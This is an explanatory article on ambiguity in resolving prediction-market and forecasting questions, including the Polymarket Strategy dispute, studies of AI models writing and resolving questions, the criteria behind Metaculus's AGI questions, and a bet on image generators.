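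Forecasting platforms resolved questions about Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024 differently. The government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. According to *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, Manifold had asked whom the electoral council would declare the winner, so the answer was plainly Maduro. Metaculus accepted the council's results "or other credible sources" and also resolved to Maduro. Polymarket named official information as its primary source but said a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. Its price for Maduro fell from 75% to 57% between 2 and 5 August, and the next day the contract, with $6.15 million bet on it, resolved to González.

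A question that resolves on the electoral council's result is easy to settle, but in a country with rigged elections its outcome is weak evidence of how people voted. A question about the true winner needs someone to weigh the evidence. Metaculus sometimes appoints that person or panel in advance, called a *Resolution Council*, but only for questions that it thinks could be among the top 1% in impact. The resolution criteria name the members, and their decision resolves the question.

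A council makes a question less likely to be voided, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgement as well as the event. This works best when they know beforehand who the members are and how they think. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of lab-grown meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline they had to find an arbiter to decide what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, because one candidate was a company's test kitchen that gave the meat away. Rethink Priorities reports that the arbiter was still unsure of the ruling after making it.

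### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

Polymarket offered a contract on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company known for its large Bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy later disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin in May, but the contract resolved No in June. Two traders sued Polymarket, as Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reported in July.

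The traders argue that the deadline applied only to the sale. Strategy sold within the period, and the later filing disclosed that sale. The opposing view is that the evidence also had to be available by the deadline. On 31 May the public had no proof of a sale, and if resolution had to wait for possible disclosures, the market might never resolve No.

Polymarket Guide separates the deadline for an event from the deadline for the data confirming it, which may arrive later within a defined grace period, as in the earthquake contracts. That supports the traders in principle, but the guide doesn't say how long to wait when a contract sets no grace period. It also says that a proposed answer can stand if the evidence supported it at the time, even if contrary information emerges later, so a No proposed before the filing is easier to defend than one proposed after it. An ordinary reader of the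 headline would still say that Strategy sold Bitcoin by 31 May, so the contract's resolution contradicted its headline.

People who lose such disputes often blame UMA's voting system. Votes count in proportion to the tokens voters have committed, so a few large holders can outvote many small ones. According to Polymarket Guide, an answer needs 65% of the vote, a failed vote goes to another round, and the result often goes to the side a large holder has switched to. The guide also says a small group of UMA community members had disproportionate influence until July 2025, when Polymarket publicly called for a more open process. After the suit ruling, traders complained of centralized power, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

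UMA is designed to give token holders a financial reason to vote honestly, but that incentive is weaker for a voter who also holds a large position in the disputed contract. Concentrated voting power is a good reason to distrust close rulings, but it doesn't show that the Strategy ruling was wrong. A panel with no stake in the contract could have read the deadline the same way.

### AI as writer and resolver

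An AI model has no position in the market and can resolve thousands of questions cheaply, so several groups have tested whether one could take on the job of resolving them. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had AI agents both write and resolve questions. The agents read news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each draft was good, unambiguous and resolvable by a program. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

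In January 2026 three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 where they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. Three needed annulment because data was unavailable. In one case the government shutdown had stopped the source from collecting it, and in the other two the permitted sources had never published the figure. The automatic resolver made four errors in the same sample. It reversed the answers to two questions, one Yes and one No, and gave definite answers to two others that it should have annulled.

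Bosse and colleagues compare the estimated annulment rate of their AI-written questions, about 4%, favourably with Metaculus' 8%. With only 100 questions checked, however, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rates could be the same. The AI-written questions also stayed open for less than three months, which gave their sources little time to disappear. Outside forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, though some flaws never matter because events don't expose them.

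The resolver rarely annuls questions, which is more worrying. It annulled only five of the 1,499, all at the prompting of Opus 4.5. If the hand-checked sample is typical, it should have annulled about 40 more. The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they relied on finding no news of it, and they needed to search the list itself.

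Wen and colleagues tested five AI models on harder cases, 259 Polymarket markets that had gone through a dispute. They asked each model three times how each market should resolve and used its majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
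| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA's rulings, which the losing traders dispute. If UMA misread a market's rules, a model that read them correctly was marked wrong. The models may also have seen the answers. They searched a web that contained reports of the results, and only an instruction in the prompt restricted them to information from before each ruling. The study gives no score for a simple rule such as always answering No, so it is hard to tell how much of the 89% reflects skill. A better test would have independent experts judge each case without knowing how UMA had ruled.

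The consistency figures may matter more to traders. If a platform announced which model and prompt it would use, traders could test borderline cases on it before betting, which they can't do with a crowd of voters. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that wording plays little part in causing disputes. That goes too far, because the models may have missed wording that does cause disputes, and Mahrous and Di Pietro found a link between hard-to-read rules and disputes in a much larger sample.

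### A drafting checklist

- Put any unusual condition in the headline. "Will a law or executive order forgive student debt?" would have warned Kalshi's traders.
- List the different ways the event could come about, and say which of them count.
- Say whether the source is the thing being forecast or only evidence for it, and what happens if sources disagree.
- Check that the source actually publishes the figure, and name a substitute or say that there won't be one.
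- Give one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence, especially when companies or governments disclose things after the fact.
- Decide how the resolver will establish a No. If that would take a search of an entire industry, narrow the question.
- Cover mixed results. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question on whether a journal article will find that speech-recognition software beats people, which doesn't say what happens if the software wins in some settings and loses in most.
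- Name the resolver, say whether they may trade, and say whether intent will guide them when the wording is unclear.
- Before opening the question, ask a few people or AI models to resolve some invented borderline cases, and rewrite whatever they disagree about.

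## Reading the Metaculus forecasts of artificial general intelligence

The most commonly quoted crowd forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, come from two Metaculus questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set a fairly low bar. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus), which opened seven months later, set a higher one.

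Both questions were open in the second half of 2026. Sometime between July and October, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the general one, each from more than 1,700 forecasters. By early December, the general question's median had moved to 15 April 2030.

The weak question's date looks odd beside what AI could already do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said they thought AGI had arrived. AGI Society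 replied that neither had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Metaculus does define AGI for its question, partly by performance on a 1984 video game.

### Four tests for a weakly general system

The weak question requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that AI had passed three of them, leaving only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing a Turing test, GPT-3 with Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. The written criteria are harder to satisfy than his list suggests, though he may well be right about what AI can do.

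The Turing test has to be of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. The medal was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation. Nobody ever won it, and the contest lapsed after 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) had five forecasters and resolved ambiguous in March 2025. The weak question didn't resolve ambiguous because it asks only for a test of the same type, so an administrator can accept an equivalent.

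The best candidate is the experiment in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time.

That is a pass by most ordinary standards, but a Loebner judge was supposed to try to identify the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus' administrators have pointed out that judges in past contests gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. A judge today could ask for something the developer forbids the model to write, and take a polite refusal as proof that it is a machine. Jones and Bergen's participants were students and paid volunteers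 with five minutes each. An administrator could justify either accepting their result or waiting for expert judges.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can only interpret by understanding the situation. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The question requires a score of 90% on a robust version of a test made up of such sentences, such as the large dataset Winogrande. GPT-3 came close to 90% on the small original test, but OpenAI reported scores on Winogrande of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4. So the system that Mollick credits probably didn't meet this criterion, though the much stronger models released since then almost certainly would.

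The mathematics criterion is a 75th-percentile score on the SAT's mathematics section, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. Blockchain.News, in its report of a later post by Mollick, misreports this as 75% accuracy. OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4. The system must work only from images of the exam pages, which current models do routinely.

The criteria may also limit the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams. Some quotations of the criteria include this limit and others omit it, which suggests that Metaculus removed it while the question was open. AI passed this test years ago if the limit doesn't apply, but with the limit the criterion would be nearly impossible to verify. Developers seldom disclose their training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has surely seen more than ten SATs.

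For the last criterion, the system has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. At 60 frames a second, the limit is 21.6 million frames. The player explores an underground maze and rarely earns points, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance. DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on this and 56 other Atari games in 2020, but it trained on billions of frames.

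Nobody seems to have published a run by a general-purpose model that meets these terms, though such a model would probably succeed. In September 2026 a hobbyist called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the puzzle game Portal to the end, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The run took 24 hours and cost $571. Most of that time was thinking time, with the game paused, and an edited video without the pauses lasts about two hours, according to InternetUA's *Результат за добу. ШІ-модель GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI пройшла гру Portal* (2026). That is far below 100 hours, but the model also received data on its character's position, which the Atari criterion would rule out. CozyBlaze advised against treating the run as a proper test.

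The same system must also pass all four tests. Mollick's three passes came from three different models, and Agent57 could only play Atari games. AGI Society draws the same distinction about the proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid dynamics. By OpenAI's account, an internal model produced the proof and Astra only formalized and checked it, so the proof is weak evidence of what Astra could have found alone. The "unified" clause probably won't delay the weak question for long, because one current model could plausibly pass every test, though someone still has to give it all four.

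### The last test sets the date

The general question has the same structure with harder tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the criteria as they stood in March 2026. A single system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions
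- average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam, usually called MMLU, that covers 57 subjects
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

Leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU since 2024, but the requirement to assemble a model car is harder to meet. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had language models control a robotic arm, simulated walking robots and a real four-legged robot. Those tasks are still a long way from fitting hundreds of small parts together.

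Since a system has to pass everything, the question resolves on the date of the last success. A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance of each test separately and combine them. Suppose that the chances of a public pass by some date are 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.60. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four have happened is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.51

The four tests aren't independent, since better AI would help with all of them, and that raises the joint chance. But however closely the tests are related, the joint chance can't exceed 0.60, because passing all four requires passing the least likely one. If the failures never overlapped, the joint chance would be 1 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.40) = 0.44. The forecast depends almost entirely on the least likely test, and further progress on the other three would barely change it.

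Even if a system can pass all four tests, the question may not resolve, because someone must also run the tests and publish the result. Suppose that the 0.60 is an 80% chance that some system will be able to pass, multiplied by a 75% chance that someone will then run the tests and publish the result. If a new model is certain to pass, the chance of resolution rises only to 0.75.

Laboratories have little reason to return to benchmarks that their models have outgrown. The results that AGI Society highlights for GPT-6 Astra come from newer tests such as OSWorld 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and for the Turing test it can cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A hobbyist with a few hundred dollars could try the Atari game, so that test may be run soon. It is much harder to organize a two-hour Turing test with skilled judges, or to supply a robot and a model kit.

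The general question accepts a single demonstration of the Turing test or the car assembly, or of something sufficiently similar, and lets administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed. This makes the question less likely to stay open over a technicality, but forecasters then have to guess how lenient the administrators will be.

### How the medians moved

| When | Weak question | General question |
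|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (approx.) | 11 Dec 2026 | 1 Jan 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | 4 Apr 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 |
| December 2025 | – | May 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | Sep 2032 |
| June 2026 (approx.) | 23 Jun 2028 | – |
| July–October 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | 15 Apr 2030 |

Older forecasts for the weak question predicted even later dates. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the figure from the start of 2020.

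Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median about 24 months away around the end of 2024, and again in June 2026. The median date moved back 18 months over that period, but the expected wait stayed the same, so the later dates in the weak column don't mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI.

A forecast behaves like this when people think an event is about equally likely in any month and it keeps not happening. A median wait of two years corresponds to a 29% chance of resolution in each year. If a year passes without a resolution and nobody learns anything else, the median is still two years away, so the forecast date moves a year later. The change after June, when the wait fell to between 10 and 14 months, needs another explanation.

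The median forecast for the general question was 5.1 years away in February 2025, 7.6 years away that October and 3.4 years away in December 2026. The first and last of those forecasts gave dates only 11 days apart, so a forecast date means little without the date on which the forecast was made. AI experts' timelines changed direction at roughly the same time. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why they had lengthened, and they were already shortening again when he published it.

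That makes changing views of AI a likely cause, but the medians alone aren't enough to separate it from other possible causes. Forecasters may have changed their minds about whether someone will stage the tests, or about how strict the administrators will be. New people also joined, and the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, both of which could have shifted the medians.

The criteria also changed. A Manifold copy of the general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves an older version that required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. By March 2026 the question no longer had a requirement for each subject. Removing it can only make the expected date earlier, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

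### Whether forecasters answer the headline

Critics of the two questions complain that many forecasters probably never read the criteria and simply say when they expect AGI. The headline encourages this, as does the general question's web address, which still contains the words "date of artificial general intelligence". If the critics are right, the median mixes forecasts of when the criteria will be met with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and nobody can correct it for resolution risk without knowing how many forecasters gave each kind.

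The other complaint is that the criteria define AGI poorly. Some critics consider them too strict, because an AI that could do all office work but couldn't assemble a toy car would still transform the economy. Others consider them too weak, because a developer could train one model specifically for each test without making it any better at unfamiliar tasks. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator won't feel comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI, but only about seven people had traded.

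Each test is a poor measure of generality on its own, but the questions require one system to pass them all, which is much harder to fake. When the questions opened in 2020, no program could both hold a conversation and play an Atari game well, and one that could would have seemed general to most people. The combination of tests has aged badly mainly because language models learned some of the skills much sooner than others. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a test of an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, describes the weak question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and attributes the fact that it is still open to *Montezuma's Revenge*.

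Some regular users do appear to read the criteria. In the comments on a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader explained a bet on No by citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system. The medians provide little evidence of whether forecasters read the criteria, because someone who ignored them would still see that the question was open and choose a date in the future.

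Most likely, the crowd is mixed, and this is a bigger problem for the weak question than for the general one. By late 2026 the weak question's median was mostly a forecast of when someone would complete and publish an awkward set of old tests. The general question still involves things that AI may not be able to do, so its median contains more information about AI. Neither median is a good forecast of when AI will be able to do the reader's job.

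These problems also affect other forecasts. Metaculus has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI, which need a start date. Forecasters expect 39.7% of the US population to be employed by then, compared with about 60% now, and put the chance of human extinction at 1%. If the general question resolves late because no system has assembled the model car, the five years will start long after AI has begun to change the economy. If a system trained for the tests causes the question to resolve early, the five years may end before much has happened.

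The median forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months. A delay in testing the Atari game would also shorten that gap, without making superintelligence arrive any sooner. In principle, superintelligence could arrive before the criteria for weak AGI are met.

### A bet on five pictures

Simpler criteria don't necessarily prevent arguments. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He had trouble with the criteria of his own bet four years earlier.

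In June 2022, image generators often muddled prompts that combined several objects. Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that this problem would be solved by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would generate ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

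That September he announced the result in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen had drawn the scenes, and he judged three of them correct. Google didn't let Imagen depict people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Vitor didn't accept that Alexander had won, and other readers objected to the robots and to details they thought were wrong or missing. Alexander withdrew the claim and the bet continued. In July 2025 he declared victory again, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, after OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn the scenes with people in them.

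The terms were very concrete, but they didn't say whether a robot could stand in for a woman, because in June 2022 neither bettor had expected a company to forbid its model to draw one. They also couldn't settle how closely a picture has to match a sentence, since two people can judge the same picture of a llama differently. Alexander was both a bettor and the first person to rule on the result. His early ruling did little harm because he reversed it and only $100 was at stake. A reversal would not have helped traders on a market that had already paid out in September 2022.
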